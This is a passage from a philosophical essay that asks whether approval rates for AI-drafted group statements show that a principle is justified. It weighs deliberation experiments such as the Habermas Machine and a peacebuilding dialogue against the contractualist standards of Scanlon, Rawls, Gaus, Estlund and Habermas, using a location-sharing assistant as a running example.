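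These proposals would make the process fairer, and so make the final approval rate more trustworthy. But they only concern each person's influence, and a person in hiding needs more than an equal share of influence.

Tessler and colleagues warn that simply expanding the procedure to larger groups and optimising for endorsement "might lead to short, bland statements that say little of substance". Their 2024 system wrote informative statements for groups of five, but a thousand people have far fewer opinions in common. Faithful drafting also becomes harder to check as groups grow. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that language models' summaries underrepresent minority views and change with the order of the contributions.

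One proposed remedy is to work in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage. A lone objector would have more influence at a table of ten than in a group of a thousand, but if her table's statement left out her objection, the later stages would start from a text without it.

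Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, offer some evidence on whether vague statements really do win more support. Their method takes a statement and a set of concrete cases, and asks a varied pool of raters whether the statement permits each case. If the average answer is x, on a scale from 0 for no to 1 for yes, the disagreement about that case is

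4 × x × (1 − x)

which is 0 when all the raters agree and 1 when they are evenly split or cannot tell. The ambiguity of the statement is the average over all the cases. For example, take the case of an assistant that gives a user's location to an estranged brother who is on the list of relatives. Rule A plainly permits this, so it scores 0. A statement that the assistant should "protect users while respecting their privacy" might divide the raters evenly and score 1.

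Contrary to what Dong and colleagues expected, more ambiguous statements did not reliably win more support across opposing groups in four public discussions on Polis. In the Habermas Machine's data, ambiguous statements received fewer "strongly agree" answers and more neutral or mildly favourable ones, while the number of people who disagreed changed little.

This counts against the suspicion that the Habermas Machine gets its approval rates from empty phrases. It also shows a weakness in the approval rate as a measure. Someone who moves from "strongly agree" to "somewhat agree" still counts as approving, so a system optimized only for the approval rate could write vague statements and lose little approval.

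The findings also have limits. The raters were language models playing various stakeholders. In a test on 20 university speech policies, their scores correlated only moderately with human raters' scores (0.48, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), and Dong and colleagues did not compare them with human ratings of the Habermas Machine's statements. Those statements also came from groups of four or five, so statements from groups of a thousand could still be bland.

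In a recent American project, the Napolitan Institute (2025) and Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, brought together five people from every congressional district, over 2,400 in all, to discuss freedom and equality online. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* explains that participants voted on propositions that AI had generated from their conversations. Power 107's *AI polling* reports that when the organisers presented the results, a woman in the audience objected that the agreement was on "very general, feel-good kinds of claims" and asked how the same people would divide over gun control or immigration. Rasmussen replied for the organisers that participants had doubted they would find common ground with anyone and were shocked by how much they found. Finding that common ground is a real achievement, but it doesn't show how they would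 divide over the issues she named.

### Agreement on both sides of a conflict

The strongest example of approval on contested matters comes from a dialogue process held during a war. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*. They ran it between April and July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations. The participants were peacebuilders from three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. Each group first held its own dialogue to build trust in the process, and about 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue.

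In each dialogue, participants answered questions anonymously on Remesh in their own languages and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could vote on every answer, so software estimated the missing votes and selected answers that seemed to have support across the relevant divisions. A language model condensed these into a short list of statements. Language experts and representatives of the different sides reviewed the list, and then all participants voted on every statement.

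The results are useful as evidence because of the final vote, in which Konya and colleagues used no AI inference and only counted who agreed or strongly agreed. In the earlier steps, software had estimated people's views, and either the model or the experts could have distorted them. Each statement's score was its lowest approval rate among the three groups, as in earlier Remesh projects.

The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% agreement in every group. Participants ranked "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first, and at least 92% of each group agreed with it. For five messages to people in the region, the lowest agreement in any group ranged from 84%, for demanding an end to occupation and settlement expansion, to 96%, for recognising both peoples' right to self-determination.

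These statements are hardly bland, given when people agreed to them, but Konya and colleagues warn that any method based only on agreement tends to favour "anodyne" statements over specific ones. Some of the ten call for things that few peacebuilders would oppose, such as condemning violence. The participants also chose to take part and already worked for peace, so their approval is not evidence about Israelis and Palestinians in general. A minimum agreement of 84% means that up to 16% of at least one group did not agree, or eight people in a group of fifty. The published results don't include their reasons.

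One objection emerged from a review, not from the ratings. In their own dialogue, the Israeli Jewish participants had listed what they would not accept from the other side, and justifying the attack of October 7th was near the top. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed the list, they raised strong concern that such a ban would unfairly constrain the joint dialogue by stopping people from explaining why the attack had happened. They agreed to rule out only claims that the attack was morally right, leaving people free to analyse its causes. The Israeli Jewish participants' support for the original statement could not have exposed the problem, because the Palestinians whom it might have silenced had not yet voted on anything.

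## Scanlon's test and why approval can miss it

The facilitators who questioned the ban on justifying the October 7th attack considered how it would affect people who had not voted on it. Scanlon's theory requires the same for every principle. Whether a principle is acceptable depends on the objections people would have reason to make from each position it puts them in, and many of those people may never have seen it.

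### What people could reject and what they do reject

The word "could" in "no one could reasonably reject" makes Scanlon's test different from any vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of causing someone gratuitous suffering. This is wrong whether or not anyone objects, because the victim always has grounds for rejecting a principle that allows it. Similarly, rule A in the location-sharing case was unacceptable before three people gave it a 1.

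Someone who judges a principle in advance doesn't know who will end up in each position. Suikkanen (2005) explains in *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections* that the judgement therefore has to rest on common knowledge about what people have reason to want, such as room for their own projects and friends. Because these reasons are generic, unusual attitudes don't affect the test. People in hiding have just as strong a complaint about being tracked even if one man would happily let anyone track him. Nor does one man's hatred of filling in forms strengthen the complaint about picking a contact. Darwall traces this concern to a 1975 essay in which Scanlon warned that if the strength of people's preferences decided how urgent their claims were, those with expensive tastes could make unreasonable demands on everyone else. Ratings have the same weakness because they also reflect how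 strong people's preferences are.

The test also covers what it is like to live under a principle over time, which someone reading the principle once may not foresee. Scanlon imagines a person who often walks past a pond where children play unsupervised. Rescuing one drowning child is a small sacrifice, but a duty to stand ready every day is a larger one. That burden may not excuse the passer-by from helping, but it does give them reason to reject a principle that lets everyone else do nothing to provide a fence or a lifeguard.

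Finally, a complaint succeeds or fails only by comparison with the alternatives, but people can rate a draft without seeing any. Someone who rates a draft 3 might rate every possible rule 3 or lower, and someone who rates it 6 might have preferred a rule that nobody drafted.

Scanlon's case for this demanding standard rests on what one could say to a person who has to bear a burden. If a woman in hiding complains about rule A, telling her that 92% of people approved it shows her only that most others don't mind. If a principle passes the test, one could tell her that its justification takes her reasons as seriously as anyone else's. Scanlon thinks we all have good reason to want to live with others on such terms.

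### Four combinations of approval and rejectability

A panel may or may not approve a rule, and someone may or may not be able to reasonably reject it. In the table, approval means that most panel members rate the rule 5 or higher.

| | No one could reasonably reject it | Someone could reasonably reject it |
|---|---|---|
| **The panel approves** | Rule B, rated by the original hundred people | Rule A, rated by the same hundred |
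| **The panel disapproves** | Rule B, rated by relatives who would lose access to the user's location | A rule that posts the user's location on a public website |

The public website is an easy case. Almost everyone would dislike it, and anyone with a stalker could reasonably reject it because rule B provides help with far less exposure.

Suppose the assistant currently lets the relatives on the panel look up the user's location whenever they like. Rule B would end this access, so most of them rate B at 2. Some do so out of worry for the user, which is a respectable reason. But the user has a stronger interest in controlling who can follow his or her movements, and B still sends help after a missed check-in. The relatives therefore cannot reasonably reject B. The rule appears in both rows because its approval rate depends on the panel, while the complaints against it stay the same.

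### Approving a rule that one could reject

People may approve a rule because they don't know how it would affect them. A user might give rule A a 6 because they forgot that an estranged brother is still on the list of relatives. This is the easiest mistake to correct, since a reminder would probably change the rating.

Resignation is harder to correct, because the person may already understand the rule. A woman whose family has always read her messages might give rule A a 5 because she has never expected anything better. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on work by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum about how people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. They argue that preferences adapted to oppressive surroundings are no more informed or rational than the ones they replaced. It can then be very hard to say which of her preferences an AI system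 should serve. Scanlon's test avoids that question, because her complaint depends on what anyone in her position has reason to want.

Deference can produce the same rating. An elderly man might want to keep his whereabouts from his children but approve rule A because they told him it is for the best. If he chose his children as contacts under rule B, nobody would have grounds to interfere. But a company would be misled if it took his approval of rule A as evidence that people in his position have no complaint.

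But most people who approve rule A are not making a mistake. They are safe under it, and their ratings are accurate about themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, and they probably would enjoy it, but it would harm the copyright holders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto, with Scanlon's contractualism as one possible justification. A veto goes further than his test, however, because a copyright holder could use it for a bad reason.

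More information would not always change the ratings given by people whom a rule leaves unharmed. Scanlon distinguishes between choosing for oneself and deciding for everyone. In his example, one person might sensibly prefer a system in which he could claim an organ from someone who needed it less, while another might just as sensibly prefer to be sure of keeping her own. If the first person rejects the principle that lets people keep their organs, he takes away an option that the second has good reason to want, so he needs a stronger reason than if the choice affected only him. Similarly, a woman with a heart condition may be right to want her relatives to know where she is. Her rating of 7 for rule A makes sense as a choice for herself, but it doesn't show that A should also cover people with dangerous relatives.

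### Refusing a rule that one could not reasonably reject

People sometimes refuse a principle because they would lose an advantage that they cannot justify to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lawn that will survive as long as at least 90% of people keep off it. Suppose the current rule lets only the members of a privileged racial minority walk on the grass. They would probably vote against a rule that kept everyone off. They would lose something under that rule, but the others have a stronger complaint against a rule that grants privileges by race. That complaint holds even though a total ban would not let the others walk on the grass either, because a person can object to how a rule treats her as well as to what it leaves her with. If the same number of permits could be given out by lottery, people might reasonably object to the total ban too, since it would deprive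 them of a harmless pleasure for no good reason.

Scanlon's account of moral thinking has a condition that deals with such refusals. Everson, in *A Unified Moral Terrain?*, quotes him as saying that in moral thinking we look for principles that people who share this aim could not reasonably reject. The objections that matter are those people would have if they were also looking for principles others could accept. Someone determined to keep a privilege no matter what can still vote without looking for such principles.

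The political philosopher Gerald Gaus defends a different standard. As Scanlon describes it, every citizen must have sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer a moral principle to having no principle on the matter. A single citizen who thinks that certain people don't deserve help can then block a duty to help them. Gaus sees this as a way of respecting each person. Scanlon replies by asking about respect for those whose need others dismiss "simply because some people think them unworthy". His reply is persuasive about what people owe one another, but less decisive about when a government may use force, where the case for letting people refuse on their own terms is stronger.

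Ratings don't show why people reject a rule. A 2 from a relative who would lose access to someone's location looks the same as a 2 from a user whom the rule would endanger.

### Statements that regulate nothing

Sometimes a group approves a text to which Scanlon's test doesn't apply, because the test is for principles. Scanlon uses "principle" to mean a claim that certain considerations are sufficient, or even conclusive, reason to act in a certain way under certain conditions. "The assistant may tell relatives when the user misses a check-in" is a principle. "Many of us value privacy, but we also worry about people who live alone" is a report of opinions. The report may be inaccurate, but it doesn't permit or forbid anything, so nobody can complain about having to live under it.

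A statement can count as a principle without settling every case. Under Scanlon's own principle about promises, which is only an outline, assuring someone that you will do something, knowing that they want the assurance and may rely on it, normally gives you a conclusive reason to do it. The word "normally" leaves room for exceptions, and we can see roughly where they lie by comparing complaints. If people had to keep a promise even when breaking it was the only way to save a third person from serious harm, that person could reasonably reject the principle. But if a promise lapsed whenever someone else would benefit slightly more from its being broken, nobody could rely on promises, which everyone has reason to want to do. The acceptable principle lies somewhere in between, and Scanlon doubts that anyone can state it more exactly in the abstract.

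One could test "the assistant should normally ask before it shares a location" in the same way, by working out who would suffer if the exceptions were wider or narrower. To check any drafted statement, one can name an act it permits or forbids, and then a person who would be worse off as a result. Many drafts will pass this check only in part. A paragraph on the voting age might recommend lowering it to 16 and then describe some members' remaining doubts. Scanlon's test applies to the recommendation, but a single rating covers the whole paragraph, and someone may approve it mainly because it describes the doubts fairly.

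Publishing a report is an act, however, and people can object to a practice of publishing certain things. Suppose an organisation released a summary that mentioned "three residents who are hiding from relatives". The statement would be true and lay down no rule, but the three residents could reasonably reject a principle that allowed the organisation to expose them.

### Whether "reasonable" already contains the verdict

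The argument so far assumes that we can tell what people could reasonably reject without first knowing what is right and wrong. Many philosophers doubt this. In 1990 Judith Thomson gave the example of torturing babies for fun. This is wrong because it is cruel, and adding that someone could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it seems to explain nothing. Scanlon tried to answer Thomson in his 1998 book, but Suikkanen counted seventeen philosophers who raised similar objections after it was published.

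The objection is that if people can reject a principle on the ground that it permits wrong acts, the test is unusable for anyone who doesn't yet know which acts are wrong and unnecessary for anyone who does. This would be a serious problem for someone who has to evaluate a machine-drafted statement, because "somebody could reasonably reject this" would only mean "I think this is wrong".

Scanlon's defenders reply that wrongness is not among the permitted grounds for rejection. Ridge (2001), in *Saving Scanlon*, argues that the critics misunderstand the theory, because the grounds must be agent-relative, meaning they refer back to the person who has them. Suikkanen's examples are "my pain" and "my relations". "It is wrong" and "it makes the world worse" don't have this form.

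Words such as "cruel" both describe an act and condemn it, so using them to compare principles could presuppose the moral verdict that the comparison is supposed to produce. Suikkanen answers that people can avoid this by replacing the word with the facts that make an act cruel, such as severe physical or psychological damage. They can then ask whether anyone's reason for wanting to inflict that damage could be as strong as the victim's reason for wanting to avoid it.

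Scanlon adds that "reasonable" is not a moral word by itself. For example, it is not a moral criticism to call someone unreasonable for refusing to believe what the evidence clearly supports. What it is reasonable to do depends on which considerations one must take into account. In Scanlon's theory, these are the personal reasons of everyone affected, with similar reasons counting equally, and he accepts that specifying them this way has a moral character.

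Scanlon's test probably has to rest on a moral assumption. Darwall imagines a utilitarian who says it is unreasonable to reject a rule that burdens you if the rule produces a net gain overall. The idea of reasonableness alone doesn't rule this out. Darwall argues that contractualism rules it out by starting from people's equal standing to demand justifications from one another. Someone who rejects that starting point will not find the test neutral.

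The formula could also be trivial. In a 2016 talk, published as *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit warned that it becomes a "concealed tautology" if "wrong" simply means "disallowed by a principle that no one could reasonably reject". Anyone could then accept it, whatever their moral beliefs. He proposed reading it instead as the substantive claim that when such a principle disallows an act, this makes the act blameworthy and impossible to justify to others, and gives the person who did it reason for remorse. Scanlon had already conceded in 2004 that he should not have presented his theory as an account of what wrongness itself is.

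These replies work best when the burdens are very unequal. We can compare mortal danger with the trouble of picking a contact without already having an opinion about whether rule A is wrong. The replies are weaker when the burdens are closer or differ in kind. One of Scanlon's principles requires people to relieve someone's "dire plight" if they can do so at a slight or moderate sacrifice. Critics say we can judge how much sacrifice is moderate only by relying on our existing moral intuitions. In his 2025 paper, Scanlon acknowledges that such judgements may be less clear than the moral conclusions they are supposed to explain. He also says that whether an interest is relevant to a given decision is "broadly speaking a moral question", and he allows that some moral questions may have no definite answer. The test therefore helps us assess rule A, but two careful people could apply it to a close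 case and disagree.

### Speaking for people outside the panel

Even someone who accepts these replies may object that a theorist who says what others "could reasonably reject" has usually not heard from any of them. A designer who has never met anyone in hiding may not think of their complaint, even though it is easy to understand once somebody mentions it. Suikkanen reports that Thomas Pogge considers it too demanding to imagine all the standpoints a principle would create. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the related point that the people most affected by a harm also tend to know more about its effects.

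Scanlon's supporters can accept all this. The test concerns what makes a principle acceptable, but people's actual reactions can still be evidence of whether a principle passes. Suikkanen explains that most people are broadly rational and generally object when others interfere with their lives, so one can assume they have reason to object.

A written objection is better evidence than a low rating because other people can examine the stated reason. Since the reason is generic, only one person needs to raise it, and that person need not be someone the rule would harm. A worker at a women's refuge could describe the danger rule A poses to people in hiding, who could stay anonymous even though the complaint would still be theirs.

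Approval is weaker evidence than this, and its strength depends on how often groups approve statements that someone could reasonably reject. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts are rejectable in this sense, and groups approve 12 of them and 72 of the other 80. Then 12 of the 84 approved drafts, or about 14%, are rejectable, compared with 20% of all drafts. Half of the 16 drafts that the groups turn down are rejectable. In this invented example, disapproval is a good reason to look for a serious complaint, but approval does little to rule one out.

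Who approves also matters. If thirty people in hiding read both location rules, understood them and still preferred A, this would be strong evidence that the description of the danger was exaggerated. It would not be conclusive, since they might be resigned to the danger. Approval from three hundred more users with friendly families would add almost no evidence.

### Two meanings of "contractualist" in AI research

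Developers often try to align an AI system with human values by training it on many people's ratings of its answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should treat these ratings as information about what people care about, not as the target itself. They want each system to follow standards that suit its role, such as assistant, and want the people with a stake in the system to negotiate those standards.

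They also separate the method for combining ratings from the standard the result must meet. A designer might average everyone's ratings or rely on annotators directly affected by a particular harm, depending on which method leads to better standards. If most annotators don't notice a certain form of discrimination, averaging their ratings will produce a harmful system, even if it accurately reflects their views.

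Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call their approach contractualist, using the word broadly to cover Rawls and Scanlon as well as contractarianism, a tradition going back to Thomas Hobbes in which self-interested people agree on rules because each of them gains. The main advantages they see in their approach are similarly practical, since developers and users with very different aims can all benefit from keeping to shared norms. They then ask for more than mutual benefit by adopting Scanlon's standard of justification to each person.

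Mutual benefit is a different test from non-rejectability because it compares a rule with having no deal, while non-rejectability compares it with alternative rules. Suppose that everyone, including people in hiding, would be slightly safer with an assistant that follows rule A than with no assistant, because it might save them after a fall. People in hiding could still reasonably reject rule A, because rule B would give them the same help without the danger. If the company threatened to withdraw the assistant unless they accepted A, they would have a reason to give in, but their complaint against A would be as strong as before.

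AI papers often treat the two ideas as nearly the same. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues state Scanlon's conditions carefully, but they also write that virtual bargaining "closely mirrors" his test. In virtual bargaining, people who cannot negotiate imagine what everyone affected would accept. This matches Scanlon's test only if the imagined parties cannot gain from threats or being able to walk away. The software Marcos-Vidal and colleagues propose comes close to meeting this condition because it compares people's reasons and ignores their bargaining power.

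*OMIT the Action* (2026), a paper on omission bias (the tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful failures to act), includes a prompt that states Scanlon's test without any bargaining. It instructs a model to consider both the people who would be burdened by acting and those who would be burdened by not acting, and not to focus on whichever party the question emphasises. But the prompt applies the test to single actions, so a model that follows it may overlook the effects of living under a general principle.

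An approval rate is better evidence that a rule benefits everyone than that no one could reasonably reject it. A woman in hiding who would otherwise have no help has good reason to give rule A an honest 5. She would have to see rule B before anyone could find out whether she had a complaint against A.

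## Rawls's hypothetical agreement and the demand for actual discussion

A man with a friendly family and a woman hiding from a violent relative will rate rule A differently, and each rating will accurately reflect the rater's own situation. Rawls dealt with such differences by asking what the two would agree to if neither knew which of them they were. That agreement is hypothetical, and Habermas, after whom the Habermas Machine is named, replied that the people a rule affects must actually discuss it. An approval rate on a machine-drafted statement usually meets neither condition, because the people who give the ratings know their own circumstances and have not argued with one another.

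### Choosing principles without knowing who you are

Rawls set out his thought experiment, the original position, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, imaginary parties have to agree on the basic principles of their society. Each party acts as a trustee for one citizen and tries to get the best terms it can for them. It won't sacrifice that citizen's interests to benefit others, and it doesn't mind if others end up with more.

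A veil of ignorance keeps each party from knowing its citizen's class, race, sex, talents, religion or idea of a good life, or how rich the society is. The party does know general facts about economics, psychology and the other sciences. It also knows that its citizen will need what Rawls calls primary goods: rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect.

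The parties choose from a list of conceptions of justice in the history of philosophy, including several kinds of utilitarianism, rather than drafting their own. They compare the conceptions two at a time and unanimously adopt the one they prefer to all the others. They can't reopen the agreement later, and citizens must be able to know and understand the principles. Rawls argued that the parties would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and an economy whose inequalities leave the worst-off better off than any other arrangement would.

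Rawls's best-known argument for this uses maximin, a rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is usually a foolish rule. Suppose one lottery ticket pays either nothing or £1,000, and another pays either a tenth of a penny or £1. Maximin picks the second ticket, because a tenth of a penny is better than nothing. That would make sense only if you needed the tenth of a penny to stay alive.

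Rawls therefore defended maximin only under three conditions: you have little or no basis for estimating the probabilities, the safe option guarantees an outcome you can accept, and the other options could leave you with one you can't. He later said that the condition about probabilities mattered least. The economist John Harsanyi thought that someone behind the veil should instead assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the principle with the highest average welfare. Rawls answered that it is irrational to gamble with one's basic liberties when there is no second chance. Even someone who likes to gamble has reason to play safe, because a person born into a repressive society might never be free to take risks.

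Rawls meant the original position for constitutions and economic systems, but one can apply the veil of ignorance to the location-sharing case. Someone who might turn out to be any user would look at the worst position under each rule. Under A, a violent relative could find them. Under a rule that never shares locations, they could lie injured and nobody would come. Under B, the worst outcome is having to pick a contact or put up with a kind of sharing they dislike, so maximin favours B.

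Harsanyi's reasoning probably favours B over A too. Let the burden of picking a contact be 1 and the burden of being in danger under A be d. With an equal chance of being any of the hundred people, the expected burden is 0.03 × d under A and 0.07 × 1 under B, so B is better if d is greater than 7/3, or about 2.3. Grave danger is surely more than 2.3 times as bad as an extra step in a menu. A still has the higher mean rating because a seven-point scale is too narrow to reflect the real difference. In the ratings, the danger counts for only about 1.7 times as much as the inconvenience (a gap of five points against three).

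### Why the parties agree and raters don't

Rawls's parties agree because the veil of ignorance gives them the same information and the same interests, so, in his words, "each is convinced by the same arguments". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* points out that this reduces a collective choice to the choice of one individual. Agreement among a hundred parties is therefore no better evidence than the judgment of one. Ratings from a hundred real people do add information, but each rating mostly shows how a draft looks from one position.

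Rawls excluded what real raters know about their own circumstances because that knowledge can lead people to accept unjust terms. In John Locke's version of the social contract, people know their own sex, race and wealth when they agree to form a government. Rawls argued that women, and men without property, might then rationally give up their political rights in return for the benefits of government, because wealthier men could hold out for terms that suited them. The agreement would be unanimous but still unjust. By the same reasoning, even 100% approval would not show that a rule is fair if some people approved it from a weak position.

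Hiding the raters' names and adding up their scores wouldn't solve this problem. An observer who knows everyone's desires, but not which person she is, is impartial in one sense, and the mean rating is a rough version of her view. Rawls objected that such an observer takes people's desires as given. If a segregated society has taught many people to want segregation, an impartial sum of their desires may favour it. His own veil of ignorance also hides people's desires and the institutions that shaped them, because he wanted principles for judging both.

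### Experiments with a simulated veil

Researchers can't make people forget who they are, but they can hide how a decision will affect them. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey did this in *Choices of Principles of Distributive Justice in Experimental Groups* (1987). Small groups of American undergraduates discussed principles for distributing income and tried to agree on one before they knew which income they would receive. They could choose to raise the lowest income as far as possible, as Rawls's theory recommends, to raise the average, or to raise the average while guaranteeing a minimum.

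The groups generally chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. Fewer than 5% of participants preferred Rawls's principle of raising the lowest income alone, making it the least popular option.

This is evidence against Rawls's prediction, but unlike his parties, the students knew their own talents and politics, and they were choosing how to divide payments in an experiment, not which liberties they would have for life. The guaranteed minimum also removes the outcomes that nobody could accept, which were Rawls's main reason for caution. Still, the students evidently cared more about gains above the minimum than his argument allows. Their principle would lead to rule B in the location-sharing case if the minimum included physical safety, because that requirement would exclude rule A before anyone compared averages.

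Weidinger, McKee and colleagues asked a similar question about AI in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023). Across five studies, 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group. In one version, participants gathered wood in a game, some in fields dense with trees and others in sparse ones. The assistant could either maximise the group's total harvest, mainly by helping in the dense fields, or give priority to the worst-off players.

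Participants who didn't know which field they would get were more likely to prioritise the worst-off than participants who did know. They were also more likely to explain their choice in terms of fairness without prompting. When they later learned their positions and had a selfish reason to switch, they stuck to their original choice more often than the others. Neither attitudes to risk nor political views adequately explained the results.

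These participants' choice fits Rawls's conclusion better than the students' choice did, though they had no option that combined a high average with a guaranteed minimum. Their reasons fit his derivation less well. Rawls's parties protect the worst-off because they might be among them, while many of these participants seem to have done so simply because they thought it was fair.

The comparison between the two groups matters more for interpreting an approval rate than which principle people chose. The options were the same, but people answered differently depending on whether they knew their own position. A company could ask its panel to rate each location rule as someone who might turn out to be any user. The answers would probably be fairer, but people can only consider positions they know about. If nobody had told the panel that some users are in hiding, a simulated veil wouldn't help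 those users.

### A contract that nobody signed

Suppose everyone behind the veil would choose rule B. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), asked why that should matter to people who never made the choice. He argued that a real contract is a reason to hold people to its terms, even if signing it was a mistake, but a hypothetical contract gives no such reason because "it is no contract at all".

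Dworkin illustrates this with a poker game in which you and I discover, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is one card short. You want to abandon the hand, but I refuse because I know I am going to win. You may say that I would have agreed to abandon it if someone had raised the possibility before the game. That may be true, but it doesn't commit me to anything. It only draws attention to your real argument, that abandoning the hand is obviously fair.

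In another of his examples, I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, when I didn't know its value. On Tuesday I discover it is valuable. It would be absurd for a court to force me to sell at that price on Wednesday on the grounds that I would have agreed on Monday. The objection applies to the original position because people behind the veil would also be choosing in ignorance. Once the veil lifts, some of them will find that another principle would have suited them better.

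Rawls's defenders accept that hypothetical agreement doesn't bind anyone. They see the original position as a way to work out what follows from convictions people already hold, such as the conviction that nobody should get better political rights for being rich. The veil represents that conviction by hiding from people how rich they are. If such convictions are sound and the reasoning from them is correct, people have reason to accept the result whether or not they ever agree to it. Dworkin himself says something close to this about the poker game, where the hypothetical agreement points to a separate argument about fairness. But the reply moves the dispute to the design of the original position, since someone who rejects the convictions behind it has no reason to accept its results.

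Approval ratings are real, but they are no more binding than a hypothetical contract. Someone who clicks "agree" on a survey hasn't promised to live by the statement, and can't promise this on behalf of the people who disagreed. Suppose a woman gives rule A a 6 while she is on good terms with her brother, and he becomes violent a year later. Her old rating is no better a reason for her to send him her location than Dworkin's ignorance of his painting's value on Monday is for making him sell it.

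Ratings also show less of the reasoning behind them than a hypothetical agreement does. The argument from the original position states premises that anyone can dispute, while a rating of 6 comes with none. This helps explain why, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no prominent contract theorist thinks a survey of people's actual attitudes could settle whether an arrangement is justified.

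### Whose acceptance counts

Rawls gave people's actual convictions a larger role in his later work. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, he accepted in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that modern societies will always contain many reasonable religions and philosophies. Citizens who use political power over one another should therefore offer reasons that others may reasonably accept. An argument from the original position justifies principles only "so far as it goes". Full justification also requires that citizens can endorse the principles for their own reasons, which may be religious for one and secular for another.

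This makes endorsement part of justification, but only the endorsement of reasonable citizens counts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, Rawls's reasonable citizens are willing to justify their principles to others and to abide by those that others can justify. They also reject the repression of other reasonable views, argue in ways others can follow, and accept that people who reason well can still disagree.

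The three people in hiding would have a strong case under this standard. Any reasonable citizen can see that physical safety matters, so it is hard to think of a reason for rule A that the three might reasonably accept. The five who dislike any sharing of their location also have a good reason, since privacy matters to everyone. But supporters of rule B can answer them with the needs of people who collapse at home, a reason the five might reasonably accept even if they weigh it differently. Rawls also applied his standard to constitutional essentials and basic justice, not to every minor rule, so he would probably let a fair procedure settle the remaining disagreement in favour of B.

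The philosopher David Estlund makes the selection of people more explicit. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he argues that a justification for political power has to be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Only qualified objections count, and one is enough to defeat the justification. The number of people who share an objection doesn't matter. Estlund notes that the qualified people's acceptance isn't enough to settle who counts as qualified, because a sect could declare that only its members count and then pass its own test. He concludes that the standard for who qualifies has to be true, and not merely acceptable to the people it selects. A company that picks a panel and then cites the panel's approval faces a similar problem.

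Estlund applies this requirement to the case for a procedure, so a law can bind people who have good reason to think it mistaken. On his view, democracy has authority partly because people holding any qualified point of view can accept that it tends to make better decisions than chance would. If a company imposed rule A, the three people in hiding could object that the company had no authority over them. If a legislature adopted A after proper debate, Estlund might call it a bad but legitimate law, unless the danger made it too unjust to tolerate. The five would be in a similar position if the legislature adopted B. Private ratings have a much weaker claim to this kind of authority, because the people giving them haven't heard one another's arguments.

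Gaus comes closest to giving all eight dissenters a veto, because he requires every citizen to have sufficient reason of their own to prefer a rule to no rule. Citizens can have different reasons, just as two people can trade apples for bananas without wanting the same fruit. But people may withhold assent out of "obstinacy, selfishness, laziness, perversity, or confusion", so Gaus doesn't count every refusal. He asks what each person would have reason to accept with adequate information and a reasonable amount of thought.

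Gaus and others avoid imagining perfectly informed and rational people, because such people's conclusions may have little to do with ours. If perfectly rational people had no religious beliefs, for example, they would see no need for religious freedom, although real societies need it badly. *Ideal Consensus, Real Diversity, and the Challenge of Public Justification* makes a related criticism of theories that require everyone to share the same reasons. Such theories have to idealise people so strongly that they exclude many actual worldviews.

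Rule A fails Gaus's standard because people in hiding have reason to prefer no location sharing at all. Whether rule B passes depends on whether the five would prefer it to no sharing once they had learned what can happen to someone who collapses alone and thought it over. If they would, B is acceptable to them even if they still dislike it. If they wouldn't, they can block it, although they have no reasonable objection under Scanlon's test. We can't tell from their ratings of 3, because nobody asked them to compare B with having no rule. An assistant that let each user opt out would avoid the problem.

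### Habermas's demand for real discussion

All these accounts allow a philosopher to work out, without consulting anyone, what other people have reason to accept. But Habermas thinks that justifying a norm "requires that a real discourse be carried out". According to his discourse principle, a norm is valid only if everyone affected agrees, or could agree, to it as a participant in such a discourse. Anyone may join, question any claim and express any need, and nobody may use force or threats. People may come to understand their own interests differently as others question them.

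In 1995 Habermas and Rawls debated their approaches in the *Journal of Philosophy*. Habermas objected that the original position lets the theorist decide beforehand which information is relevant, so that one person can work through the whole argument. He wanted real people to keep all their knowledge and try to see the matter from everyone else's perspective. He also urged Rawls to distinguish whether principles are justified from whether citizens accept them, since a stable consensus might show only that a principle keeps the peace.

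Rawls replied that his critics should distinguish the points of view of the imaginary parties, of citizens in a just society, and of "you and me", who are assessing the theory. The parties don't discuss anything, but you and I do, and we can reject the original position if it represents our convictions badly. This is a good answer to the charge that Rawls left no room for discussion, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about missing information, because a theorist can't put a position behind the veil without having thought of it.

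The location-sharing case shows how discussion could help. Someone could describe the danger to people in hiding, people who mind the extra step could ask whether B is necessary, and someone else might suggest a simpler way to choose a contact. The participants' approval would then reflect reasons that others had tested.

But the people with the most serious objections may be unable to take part safely, and future users can't take part at all. Habermas's principle covers them only through the words "could agree", so someone again has to judge what absent people would say. And no actual discussion is completely open or free of pressure. So discussion is better seen as a way to find and test objections than as a guarantee that none remain.

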